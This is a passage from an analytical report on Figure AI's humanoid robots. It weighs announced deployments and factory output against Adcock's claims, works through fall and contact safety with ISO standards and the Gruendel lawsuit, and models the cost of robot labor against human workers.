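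The two companies described the agreement differently. Adcock said that Figure's humanoids could go to work "across diverse industries instantly", and Figure listed "Deployment at Scale" first among its highlights. Catalyst Brands wrote that the partnership was in its "initial phase" and that the companies would now identify the best uses for the robots. Neither announcement included a price, a number of robots or a date for regular work.

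Brookfield, one of Figure's investors, also has a large stake in Catalyst Brands, as both announcements acknowledged. Brookfield can introduce Figure to many more businesses, but the Catalyst deal is weaker evidence of demand than BMW's would be, because a company that shares an investor with Figure may have other reasons to try its robots.

In July 2026, Adcock promised several customer deployments within 90 days, a period that ended in October. In early December, Modern Robotics still named only BMW and Catalyst Brands as customers, both of which Figure had announced before he made the promise. He does not appear to have kept it publicly, though Figure may have started work for others privately, since some companies do not want competitors to know that they are testing robots.

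### From one robot a day to one an hour

Figure's manufacturing has grown faster than its list of customers. In late April 2026, Figure reported that its factory, BotQ, had delivered more than 350 Figure 03s and gone from making one a day to one an hour in under 120 days. The company called this a 24-fold increase, but that is true only if the factory runs 24 hours a day. With an eight-hour day, the increase would be eightfold.

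The main difficulty was quality. By April, just over 80% of finished robots passed the final checks the first time, and the rest needed more work before leaving the line. The rate on the battery line was 99.3%. Before approving a robot, Figure also has it squat, jog and do shoulder presses thousands of times so that weak parts fail in the factory rather than in use.

Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November, according to Koetsier. That implies it built about 650 robots in a little over six months, or three to four a day. The average would be higher if Figure reached the milestone some time before announcing it, but probably still well below one an hour around the clock.

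An earlier forecast was also too high. Koetsier's *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month* estimated that Figure shipped about 150 robots in 2025, then 60 in February 2026, 120 in March and potentially 240 in April. If shipments had kept doubling, Figure would have passed 1,000 in June.

The table compares recent output with the rates that Figure and Adcock have talked about.

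| Rate | Robots per year |
|---|---|
| Average from late April to early November 2026 | About 1,200 |
| One an hour, 40 hours a week | About 2,100 |
| One an hour, day and night | 8,760 |
| BotQ's initial capacity, as announced in October 2025 | Up to 12,000 |
| BotQ at full rate, according to Adcock in November 2026 | About 40,000 |
| Adcock's longer-term target | 1 million |

When Figure launched Figure 03, it also set a goal of building 100,000 robots in four years. It built about 1% of them in the first 13 months. Factories usually make most of their output late in such a plan, so Figure could still meet the goal, but it would need to average about 2,800 robots a month from November 2026 onward.

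The target of a million a year comes from Sourcery's interview with Adcock, which described a plan to reach it from "thousands of units this year". By November, Figure had not built thousands of Figure 03s in total. To make a million a year, Figure would have to finish a robot about every 32 seconds, day and night, which is roughly 800 times its recent rate. This is physically possible, since carmakers build larger machines in such numbers, but carmakers have buyers for them.

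Low output does not necessarily mean the factory has a problem. Figure has already designed Figure 04, and it would make little sense to stockpile a model it is about to replace.

### Where are the robots?

The number of robots Figure has built is a poor measure of how many work for customers. Figure also ships robots from BotQ to its own research and data-collection teams, so Koetsier's estimates of robots "shipped" may include some that were not sold.

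| | Best available number |
|---|---|
| Figure 03s built | At least 1,000 by early November 2026 |
| Robots on Figure's campus | "Well over a thousand" in mid-November 2026, according to Adcock |
| Robots working for customers | No public total. BMW had one working at a time in spring 2025 |

Adcock gave the campus number on the *Moonshots* podcast, according to Modern Robotics, and said that 700 to 800 people worked there. By his count, the campus has more robots than staff. If his number and the production total are both right, very few Figure 03s can be anywhere else, unless the campus count includes many older robots. A few may be in Spartanburg and Reno, but probably only a small fraction of the robots built do regular paid work.

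Figure has good reasons to keep so many robots. A fault that appears once in 5,000 hours might take years to find with one robot, but a thousand running together should reveal it within hours. The company wrote that its larger fleet had already exposed failures that had not appeared at a smaller scale. It has also built software to monitor the robots and a service operation to repair them, both of which it would need before sending hundreds to customers.

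Testing robots on Figure's own campus is a limited substitute for using them in a customer's building. Figure's staff know how the robots behave and can fix them quickly, whereas a warehouse manager has orders to send out and may unplug a robot that keeps stopping. Internal testing also can't show whether paying customers will find the work worth the price.

### Promises and delivery

An October 2026 Forbes profile of Adcock concluded that the gap between what the robots can do and what he says they will do next "remains wide". Modern Robotics quoted that judgment and added that Figure had published few deployment numbers.

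Adcock said in BMW's June press release that the BMW project "proved that humanoids are no longer lab experiments". Figure's fast progress partly supports him. The company did not have a walking robot until 2023, and by the spring of 2025 one was working on a live car production line. He also expects each improvement in Helix to help with many jobs at once. If he is right, the number of customers could stay small for years and then rise very quickly, so today's total would be a poor guide to later growth.

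Adcock's record on manufacturing is also stronger than his record on customers. Figure set up its own factory, made its robots much faster to build and produced at least 1,000 of them. He described a fleet in operation with BMW when one robot was practicing, although that robot started the job soon afterward. The deployments he promised in July had not appeared in public by December. His statements about customers are therefore a more reliable guide to Figure's aims than to what it has done.

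Forbes's judgment holds up, at least for paid work. Figure has shown that a humanoid can do one factory job for months, but it has not published evidence of a customer using its robots for several different jobs. That range of work would distinguish a general-purpose robot from an expensive machine for loading parts.

### How do Figure's rivals compare?

Other American makers have also announced far more robots than they have put to work. Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit moves containers in warehouses, has the longest commercial record in the industry, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it must publish details that Figure can keep private.

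Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, and it sold no robots in that period. It had commitments for nine facilities, but customers had confirmed only one deployment, and its flagship customer had three robots. A buyer with ties to the company had ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, with shipments due to start in 2027. Figure does not publish its revenue, so it may be doing better or worse.

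Apptronik, based in Texas, has a plan on a similar scale. The company and its logistics partner GXO aim to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan depends on successful trials and is not a firm order for 1,000 robots.

Tesla is harder to compare because there seems to be no reliable public count of Optimus robots doing regular factory work. Musk repeated his timelines for Optimus at the company's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026.

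Adcock considers "the collective China" to be Figure's closest competitor. Chinese companies are also moving into factories, and The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) reported a factory milestone for Xiaomi in early November. The same round-up covered an effort by AgiBot, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, to measure how much productive work its robots do. That measure would be more useful than sales figures, because many buyers do not use humanoids for work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October that customers around the world had installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. He estimated that only a few thousand were working, and that customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment.

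## Are the robots safe around people?

Figure has not yet shown publicly that its robots are safe to share a room with. A humanoid can fall on people, hit them or trap them against something hard. Figure's former head of product safety alleges in a lawsuit that the company disregarded such dangers, which Figure denies. The international standard for robots that must balance to stay upright was still a draft in 2025, and it covers industrial use, not homes.

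### Why an off switch is not enough

A factory arm has an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, and brakes then hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall.

A gentler option is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or sits down before switching itself off. But this takes time and requires working motors, sensors and balance software. If someone presses the button because a knee motor has failed, the robot may not be able to crouch. Drew reports in *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* that the companies drafting safety standards for humanoids disagree about how strict the rules should be.

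The energy of a fall is easy to estimate. Suppose Figure 03, which weighs 61 kilograms and is 1.73 meters tall, topples like a stiff pole with its weight spread evenly. Its center of mass drops by half its height, so the energy is

E = mgL/2 = 61 × 9.8 × 1.73/2 ≈ 520 joules

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the height. A 5-kilogram bowling ball dropped from more than 10 meters would land with about the same energy. The robot's head would hit the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 meters per second (16 mph). Starting from a lean of five degrees, the whole fall would take a little over a second, which is not long for someone kneeling nearby to get out of the way.

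A real robot would probably buckle at the knees, so its head would land more slowly, and the floor would absorb much of the energy. But a fall is still far more dangerous than a bump from a walking robot, which has only about 44 joules of kinetic energy at its top walking speed.

The risk also depends on how often the robots fall, and Figure does not appear to have published a rate. If a robot worked five hours a day and fell once every 1,000 hours on average, it would fall about every 200 days. Across 1,000 households with one robot each, there would be about five falls a day, too many for the company to treat as rare accidents, though most would probably hurt nobody.

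### Brooks's argument about size

Brooks, who doubts that video can teach robots dexterity, argues in the same essay that walking humanoid robots can injure people nearby when they stumble. People's tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next, but humanoid robots are stiff and recover from a stumble by rapidly pumping energy into their legs. If the recovery works, the legs push against the ground and that energy drains away within a few hundred milliseconds. Otherwise, the fast-moving metal legs can swing freely and hit anyone in the way.

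Brooks warns against assuming that larger humanoids are safe because many people have felt unthreatened beside small ones. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions is also twice as wide and twice as deep, so it has eight times the mass. At the same speed, its limbs have eight times the kinetic energy. He adds that the increase could be larger. A leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold, so the bigger robot may need proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

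For a fall, even his basic calculation is too low, because the larger robot is heavier and also falls farther.

| Height compared with the small robot | Mass, and energy at the same speed | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 2 times | 8 times | 16 times |

Real robots are not exact scale models, though. The Unitree G1, a popular small humanoid from China, is 1.32 meters tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. By the pole calculation, a falling Figure 03 has about 2.3 times as much energy as a falling G1. That is a large difference, but much smaller than the table's bottom row might suggest, partly because the G1 is more than half Figure 03's height and is heavy for its size.

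Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot. He once stood too close to Agility's Digit when it fell, and he has not gone near a walking one since. He expects regulators and certifiers to keep humanoids out of areas with people until someone invents a safer way for them to walk.

A reader who appeared to speak for Agility replied under the essay that customers can keep a robot in a work cell, an area separated from people, as they do with other industrial robots. The reader added that a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave the cell was "conservative". Brooks was unconvinced. Work cells are also little help to Figure in homes, where a robot would work in rooms that people use, such as bedrooms and kitchens.

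### How hard can a robot safely push?

A robot can also hurt someone without falling. Engineers distinguish two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, the robot hits a person who can recoil, as when its elbow swings into their chest. In a quasi-static contact, it traps part of the body against something, such as a hand against a countertop. Trapping is often worse because the force continues until the robot lets go.

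ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets limits on the force a robot may exert on a person, based largely on tests of when pressure begins to hurt. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the person is trapped and 280 if the contact is brief. Holding up a 20-kilogram load, Figure 03's stated maximum, takes about 196 newtons. So any robot strong enough for that job could exceed the trapping limit, and its sensors and software have to stop it from doing so.

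The specification also gives a way to turn the force limit into a speed limit:

v = F/√(μk), where μ = 1/(1/m<sub>H</sub> + 1/m<sub>R</sub>)

Here F is the allowed force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m<sub>H</sub> and m<sub>R</sub> are the moving masses of the person and the robot. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter. Treating Figure 03 as a single solid mass of 61 kilograms gives a speed limit of 0.36 meters per second. Its top walking speed is 1.2 meters per second, more than three times that limit.

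The calculation suggests that a humanoid would have to move very slowly near people or reliably avoid touching them. A bump from Figure 03 could exceed the limit without breaking a rib, because the limit is meant to prevent pain as well as injury and the calculation leaves out the robot's padding. Two people who collide in a hallway could easily exceed the same limit.

### Gruendel's allegations

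Robert Gruendel, an engineer with more than 20 years of experience in robot safety, came to Figure from Amazon. He officially started as principal robotic safety engineer on October 7, 2024, and Figure dismissed him on September 2, 2025. On November 21 he sued Figure in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

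Gruendel's best-known allegation concerns impact tests on Figure 02. Kalil writes in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a detailed summary of the complaint, that the robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the forces were more than twice what it takes to break an adult's skull. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

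Such forces are physically plausible for a machine of this size, and a hammer can produce them too. How much danger they represent depends on how fast the robot moves during normal work, and on whether anything reliably stops it before it hits someone. Many of Gruendel's other allegations are about those safeguards. In Kalil's summary, they include the following:

- A malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee.
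- A robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.
- Employees stood close to robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.
- The robots could not reliably sense when a person was near.
- Figure dropped work on certifying the emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic".

Reports disagree about the depth of the gash in the refrigerator. Kalil gives it as a quarter of an inch, while Robotics & Automation News, relying on the website Futurism, gives three-quarters. The smaller number is more common in the coverage. The refrigerator and kicking incidents on this list were near misses in which no one was hurt.

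Gruendel also says he wrote a detailed safety plan after Adcock pressed him on what putting robots in homes would require. According to the complaint, executives showed investors a rigorous plan and then weakened it once the funding round closed. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports the allegation that Figure "gutted" the plan. The complaint alleges that Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, downgraded commitments that investors had heard were central to the robot's development.

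The dates are tight but possible. Figure announced the round on September 16, two weeks after it dismissed Gruendel, so at least part of the round would have to have closed before the announcement, which is common. Kalil describes the allegation as defrauding investors, but this is an employment case in which Gruendel is seeking money for himself, including lost wages and punitive damages.

### Figure's answer

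In a statement quoted in Gadget Review's *The Steel-Door Warning*, Figure calls Gruendel's allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The company says it fired him "for poor performance" and has an "unwavering commitment to the highest safety and operational standards".

Gruendel says Figure gave him a different reason at the time, a "change in business direction". He also says that only weeks earlier he had received a raise and a review, dated July 29, that praised his "continued growth and impact". If he can produce the review, Figure will have to explain what went wrong in the five weeks between it and his firing. It may be able to, since managers sometimes write generous reviews and employers often give vague reasons for firing people.

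Figure could also point to a LinkedIn post from June 30, 2025, in which Gruendel wrote that the company's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first, and that he believed it had designed the safest lithium-ion battery of any humanoid on the market. This praise is somewhat at odds with his account of a company that ignored safety. But the post was about the battery, and an employee arguing with managers in private may still praise the company in public.

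Both sides agree that Gruendel worked on safety at Figure and that Figure fired him. The test results, the near misses, the weakened plan and the motive for firing him remain allegations. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics wrote that no court had tested any of the claims at trial. No major news outlet appears to have reported a ruling, a settlement or a counterclaim by Figure.

In April 2026, after hearing from Figure, Gadget Review corrected its article to clarify that Gruendel had not filed a "federal whistleblower lawsuit". The likely reason is that he is suing in federal court under California law. Under the state's main whistleblower statute, an employee must show that reporting a problem contributed to the firing. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway.

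A verdict might not show whether the robots are safe. If Gruendel shows that Figure punished him for raising reasonable concerns, he could win even if later tests proved the robots safe. Figure could win by proving that he did his job badly, even if he was right about the danger. Documents that come out during the case, such as test reports and emails about the safety plan, would be more useful to a future customer than the verdict.

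### What Figure says it has done

In January 2025, Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety and put Gruendel in charge of it. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, the company lost the center's leader within eight months.

Figure 03's soft coverings and foam address some of these hazards. Padding lowers the force of a blow by stopping the moving part over a longer distance, since the average force is the energy divided by that distance. If a forearm hits someone with 10 joules of energy and stops over 5 millimeters, the average force is 2,000 newtons. If foam increases the stopping distance to 20 millimeters, the average force falls to 500 newtons.

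The impact tests in the lawsuit were on Figure 02, so the results may not apply to a robot with softer coverings. But a few centimeters of foam can't do much to protect a person if the robot falls on them. If even a tenth of the fall's 520 joules were transferred to the person over a distance of 2 centimeters, the average force would be 2,600 newtons.

A large battery can also catch fire. Figure says it built protection into the cells, their connections, the pack and the electronics that manage them. It also says the battery passed UN 38.3, a set of tests, including vibration, shock and short circuits, that lithium batteries must pass before companies can ship them. The tests are a sensible minimum, but they were designed for transport and do not show how the battery would behave after years of falls in a home.

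Figure does not appear to have published impact forces for Figure 03 or tests of how reliably it detects people. Publishing those results would be a better answer to Gruendel than a general statement about safety.

### The standards

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the workplaces that use them | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Force and pressure limits for contact with people | Published in 2016; ISO moved its main content into ISO 10218 in 2025 |
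| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively, including humanoids | Still a draft in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including household helpers | Published in 2014 |

Under ISO 10218, safety depends on the whole job, not just the robot. A slow, padded robot may be safe carrying towels but dangerous carrying a kitchen knife. Under the standard, the company installing a robot should assess the risks of the specific task and place, then reduce them with measures such as fences, speed limits and sensors that stop the robot when someone comes near.

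This works less well for a robot that walks. Failure First, a blog critical of the industry, points out that the contact limits assume an arm fixed in one place, but a humanoid can approach a person from any direction. The limits on force and pressure still make sense, because the same impact hurts just as much whether or not the robot can walk. But the usual response to danger, cutting the power, can create a new hazard by making the robot fall.

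ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. Companies including Agility and Boston Dynamics have worked on it. ISO standards usually take about three years to write, so a finished version before 2027 would be unusually quick. Until it is finished, a factory can still use humanoids under the existing rules, most easily by keeping people away from them.

The neural networks are another difficulty. For many safety functions on industrial robots, engineers aim for performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a function runs for n hours without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. The 1,250 hours at BMW could therefore show only that a function fails less than about once in 400 hours. Showing less than one failure per million hours would take 3 million failure-free hours, or about four months for 1,000 robots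 running day and night.

Figure has a fleet of that size, but it also keeps updating Helix, and a new version might behave differently near people. Engineers usually address this by building a separate, simpler safety system that can override the main software. For example, it might slow the arms whenever a sensor detects someone within reach. Engineers can test that system thoroughly and leave it unchanged while the main software changes. The safety system still can't guarantee that the robot won't fall.

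### Homes with children and pets

A factory can train its workers, mark the floor and send visitors away. In a home, a toddler may run up behind the robot, grab its leg or hang from its arm, and a cat may lie down where the robot is about to step. The robot might then have a fraction of a second to choose between stepping on the cat and losing its balance.

The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on tests with adults. A small child has a lighter body and a more fragile skull, and the child's head may be level with the robot's hands. A force that barely hurts an adult could do much more harm to a child. ISO 13482 covers household robots, but ISO published it years before anyone was close to selling a full-size humanoid for the home.

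Most household products in the United States do not need government approval before they go on sale. Manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. This requirement might bring a bad joint or battery to light after the robots reach homes, but it would not set a limit beforehand on how often a robot may fall near a child.

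Figure's 30-home trial did not show whether the robots are safe around people either, because the published results do not separate attempts that staff stopped for safety from ordinary failures such as a missed toy. A separate count of the safety stops would at least show how often staff thought the robot was about to do harm.

The simplest precaution would be to run the robot only while everyone is out. It could make the beds and fold the towels during school hours, with the dog in another room. But that would rule out some of the most valuable work people hope humanoids will do, such as helping an older person out of bed. Brooks uses this kind of care as his example because the person has to lean on the robot and so can't stay 3 meters away.

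## Could a humanoid do manual work more cheaply than the alternatives?

At a lease of $500 a month, a humanoid that works at half human speed could undercut a person who earns $20 an hour if it needs less than about 20 minutes of human help per hour. Figure has not published the speeds, repair costs or amounts of help that would show whether its robots can do this for customers. Adcock bases his view of the market on the claim that human labor is half of world GDP. That is about right, but probably less than half of labor income comes from manual work.

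### Is human labor half of world GDP?

In an interview transcribed on Coconote, a note-taking service, Adcock says of the commercial workforce that "roughly half of GDP is human labor". Estimates from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, support this figure. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, was an estimated 52.6% worldwide in 2025, down from 53.0% in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

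His dollar amounts vary more. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 156* (2025), a set of podcast notes, gives $50 trillion to $60 trillion. He gave TIME a figure of about $40 trillion, and he gave Sourcery one of $30 trillion to $40 trillion in annual wages. World GDP is roughly $117 trillion, so the ILO's estimate of labor's share comes to about $62 trillion. His lower figures may cover only wages, while the ILO also counts employers' social contributions and the labor income of self-employed people, such as farmers and shopkeepers, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains.

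The ILO's figure also covers surgeons, programmers and bank managers. A robot that stacks shelves competes only for the manual part, which the ILO does not report separately. A rough estimate needs two numbers: f, the fraction of workers who do manual jobs, and r, their average pay as a fraction of everyone else's. The manual share of labor income is then

s = fr/(fr + 1 − f)

TIME's *Brett Adcock* counts more than 20 million US jobs that involve manual labor, about one in eight. A broader definition that includes cooks, drivers, cleaners and care aides would cover about two in five. The share is higher still worldwide, because about a quarter of workers are in farming. The pay ratios below and the 65% in the last row are assumptions.

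| Definition of manual work | Workers (f) | Relative pay (r) | Share of labor income | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with U.S. job numbers | 12.5% | 60% | 8% | 4% |
| Broad, with U.S. job numbers | 40% | 55% | 27% | 14% |
| Broad, for the whole world | 65% | 50% | 48% | 25% |

The two broad estimates put manual work at a seventh to a quarter of world GDP, or roughly $16 trillion to $30 trillion a year. That is well below Adcock's figure of half, but it would still be a very large market.

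Robot makers could not expect to collect all of it. Adcock told Sourcery that a successful humanoid company could have "tens of trillions of revenue". But in an August 2024 interview, summarized in Ray Data Co's *The Man Taking on Tesla in the Race for Humanoid Robots* (2024), he said that robot labor and renewable energy would push the cost of goods and services toward zero. These predictions are hard to reconcile. If a robot does $20 worth of work for $5, its maker receives $5 and someone else keeps the other $15. At that price, all the work in the lower broad estimate would bring in about $4 trillion. Customers would probably buy more work if it were cheaper, but they would have to buy several times as much to make up the difference.

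But GDP leaves out unpaid housework, such as parents folding their own towels, so the half-of-GDP claim excludes much of the work that Figure designed its current robot to do.

### Do robots need legs?

Adcock favors the human shape because, as he told TIME, "the world was built for humans". He argues that a robot that interacts with the world as people do could automate "a huge range of tasks", and customers would not have to rebuild their workplaces. He adds that because one such robot could do many jobs, factories could make it in huge numbers and bring down its cost.

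The point about buildings is strongest for places with stairs, ladders and narrow gaps. But many workplaces, such as warehouses, factories and hospitals, have flat floors, wide doors and elevators because people there already push carts, pallets and beds.

Moxi, a hospital robot from Diligent Robotics, takes advantage of this. It has a wheeled base and one arm, and carries medicines, supplies and laboratory samples between departments. It can't climb stairs or lift a box with two hands, but it stays upright when its power goes off, so it avoids one of the main hazards of a walking robot. Wheels also need fewer parts than legs. A Figure robot has about 40 motors, according to The Free Press Journal, and a humanoid's legs typically use about 12, including some of the most powerful.

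However, a robot can have arms without legs, and one with two good hands on a wheeled base could use most human tools and shelves. Legs are worth their cost where the robot has to climb, step over things or squeeze past furniture, so they are more useful in a crowded house than in a modern warehouse.

Employers can also change the building. In many Amazon warehouses, low wheeled robots slide under shelves and carry them to the workers, so the workers don't have to walk the aisles. Such a redesign is expensive, and a small firm in an old building may never be able to justify it. A humanoid would suit that firm better than it would suit a company planning a new warehouse, since the company can design the floor around simpler machines.

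### One machine for many jobs

A general-purpose robot could unload a truck in the morning and clean the floor in the afternoon, while a palletizing machine would sit idle once the last pallet was full. The robot could also move to a new task when a factory changed its product, whereas a machine built to hold the door of one car model may be scrap when the carmaker redesigns the door.

But a specialized machine usually does its one job much better. O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* that industrial robots that repeat a single task have a speed and precision that today's humanoids, and people, struggle to match. In the home, a cheap dishwasher washes a whole load at once, so leasing a humanoid to wash plates by hand would make little sense. Figure's robots load and unload the dishwasher instead.

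Much of the work left for humanoids is in gaps like this one, between machines that already do most of the job. People do a lot of this work, but each gap is small and different from the next, so a humanoid must be able to learn new tasks cheaply. Figure hasn't yet shown that its robots can do this, since it used a separately trained version of its network for each chore in its 30-home trial.

Even a versatile robot can do only one thing at a time. A restaurant needs people to cook, carry plates and wash dishes simultaneously at lunchtime, so one humanoid that could do all three jobs would not replace three people. If the restaurant bought three humanoids, they would have little to do at four in the afternoon.

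### Would higher volume make them cheap?

Manufacturers often find that each doubling of the total number of units they have made cuts the cost per unit by a roughly constant percentage, a pattern known as Wright's law. If the percentage is d, the cost after k doublings is

C<sub>k</sub> = C<sub>0</sub>(1 − d)<sup>k</sup>

Figure has made about 1,000 robots of its current model. Reaching 1 million would take about ten doublings. If each doubling cut the cost per robot by 15%, the cost would fall by 80% overall. If each cut it by 5%, the cost would fall by 40%. Adcock's expectation of much cheaper robots is therefore reasonable if Figure can sell that many.

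Figure would have to make its robots useful before it could sell that many. Adcock told Sourcery that he could place many robots with commercial customers today "if they were already ready", which suggests that sales are limited by the robots' readiness rather than by demand. Higher volume would also help competitors that make wheeled robots, which use many of the same batteries, cameras and motors and would become cheaper as those parts did.

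### What do the robots cost now?

Figure has not published what it spends to make a robot. Adcock has claimed that Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, Figure 02, and he repeated the claim in November 2026, according to Koetsier. If Figure 03 costs $20,000, Figure 02 would have cost $200,000, which is plausible for a robot with mostly machined parts. In 2024 Adcock thought a humanoid could cost less than $20,000 if enough were made. In 2025 he forecast $20,000 to $30,000, according to Grabien, a media-clip service.

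Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that business customers pay Figure about $1,000 per robot per month, including maintenance, software updates and support. Adcock's better-known range of $300 to $500 a month is a target for leasing robots to homes, not a current price for warehouses.

Other companies do publish prices. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) lists prices for Neo, a home humanoid from 1X, and *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of robotics news, gives prices for two more humanoids. The price of the cheapest robot below comes from *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026).

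| Robot | Price | Availability or running time |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, for businesses | About $1,000 a month (Sacra's estimate) | Five hours per charge |
| Figure 03, for homes | $300 to $500 a month (Adcock's target) | Not yet on sale |
| 1X Neo | $20,000, or $499 a month | Sold to U.S. homes |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | About three hours per charge |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | $20,000 (projected) | U.S. deliveries in 2028 or later |
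| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Second batch of 100 planned for fall 2026 |

These machines differ so much in strength, skill and readiness that the cheapest may not be the best value. Tuesday Labs is taking deposits for Voxel, which still needs a major hardware redesign. Nori's robot learns tasks from its owner, which suits a hobbyist better than someone who only wants the laundry done.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a humanoid. Figure 03 has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts five hours, so it uses about 0.46 kilowatts on average, which costs about 8 cents an hour at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adcock admits that current humanoids use energy less efficiently than people do, but doubling their efficiency would save a customer only 4 cents an hour.

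The robot's working life matters much more, and Figure does not appear to have published an estimate of it. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to make and brings in $500 a month. Figure would need 40 months to recover that cost, before paying for repairs, support or interest. At 160 working hours a month, the robot would have to last 6,400 hours, about five times the total hours that Figure's robots ran at BMW. If it brought in $300 a month, it would have to last more than five and a half years.

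### The cost of an hour's work

A fair comparison with a person has to allow for the robot's speed and for the time people spend helping it. The cost of getting as much done as one person does in an hour is

C = (L/H + wa)/v

where L is the monthly lease, H the robot's working hours per month, w the helper's hourly pay, a the fraction of each robot hour that needs help, and v the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

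Take the following assumptions:

- The lease is $500 a month, the top of Adcock's range for homes.
- The robot works 160 hours a month, like a full-time employee.
- It works at half human speed.
- It needs 15 minutes of help per hour from someone who earns $20 an hour.

The lease costs about $3.13 an hour and the help costs $5, for a total of $8.13. But the robot needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so matching an hour of human work costs about $16.25. That is less than the $20 a person would earn for doing the job alone. The table shows how the result changes with the robot's speed and the amount of help it needs.

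| Robot's speed | No help | 5 minutes per hour | 15 minutes per hour | 30 minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of human speed | $12.50 | $19.17 | $32.50 | $52.50 |
| 50% | $6.25 | $9.58 | $16.25 | $26.25 |
| 75% | $4.17 | $6.39 | $10.83 | $17.50 |
| 100% | $3.13 | $4.79 | $8.13 | $13.13 |

Starting from the $16.25 case, doubling the robot's speed reduces the cost the most, to $8.13. Halving the help it needs reduces the cost to $11.25, and halving the lease reduces it to $13.13. But a robot that already works at human speed has little to gain from further increases in speed, whereas its makers can keep reducing the help it needs. Eliminating that help would save $10 in this example, which is more than the saving from doubling the speed.

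For breaking even with a person, speed and help count equally. If the worker and the helper earn the same wage, the robot is cheaper only when

v − a > L/(Hw)

With these assumptions, the right-hand side is about 0.16. A robot working at half human speed can therefore need help up to 34% of the time, or almost 21 minutes per hour, before it stops saving money. At a quarter of human speed, the limit falls to under 6 minutes. A robot that works at half speed and needs 30 minutes of help per hour can't save money even if the lease is free, because the helper could have done the same work alone in those 30 minutes.

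At Sacra's estimate of $1,000 a month, the robot in the example would cost $22.50 per hour of human output, more than the person. Running it for two shifts would bring the cost back down to $16.25. Charging a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery at 2 kilowatts takes a little over an hour, so a Figure 03 could in theory work more than 19 hours a day. The lease would then cost much less per hour of work, but the robot would wear out sooner and the company might charge more. Longer hours also would not reduce the help needed in each hour.

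The amount of human help a robot needs probably varies greatly between jobs. Metatrends reported a single error in 67 hours. If a person took 15 minutes to fix it, help would average 13 seconds and cost about 7 cents per hour of robot work. At half human speed, the robot would then produce an hour's worth of human output for about $6.40.

Unfamiliar homes are much harder. Suppose a robot does 12 five-minute chores an hour and fails at 44% of them, the failure rate of Figure's robots in the September trial. It would fail about five times an hour, and if someone spent two minutes fixing each failure, it would need more than 10 minutes of help. At 30% of human speed, a generous assumption for a robot that takes five minutes to fold four towels, the cost would be about $22.

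A person can help the robot remotely, as Hale's warning about Neo's "teleoperation catch" suggests. 1X can have an employee steer the robot through a chore it has not learned. If the remote helper earned $5 an hour instead of $20, the original example would cost $8.75. Some of the saving would come from cheaper human labor rather than better software.

Adcock told Sourcery that he wanted a home robot to do seven to ten hours of work a day without failures or human intervention, "every day forever". Such a robot could be slow, because nobody has to wait while it folds laundry overnight. At $25 an hour, $500 a month would pay a cleaner for 20 hours. A robot that cost the same and needed no help would be better value if it did more than 40 minutes' worth of a person's housework each day, even if that took it two hours.

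### Compared with other machines

A wheeled robot might cost less to lease than a humanoid, but the saving from that alone would be modest. At $350 a month, with the same speed and need for help, it would produce an hour's worth of output for $14.38 instead of $16.25. It could save more by avoiding falls and other stoppages, since at half speed each minute of help per robot hour adds about 67 cents to the cost of that output.

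Fixed automation requires a large payment at the start, so its cost per hour depends on how much work there is. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 to buy and install, lasts five years and is cheap to run. Its cost per hour would match the humanoid's $16.25 if it replaced about 6,150 hours of human work a year, roughly the hours of three full-time employees. The machine would therefore be the better purchase for a warehouse with ten people on the same task, though a warehouse with only one might do better with a humanoid.

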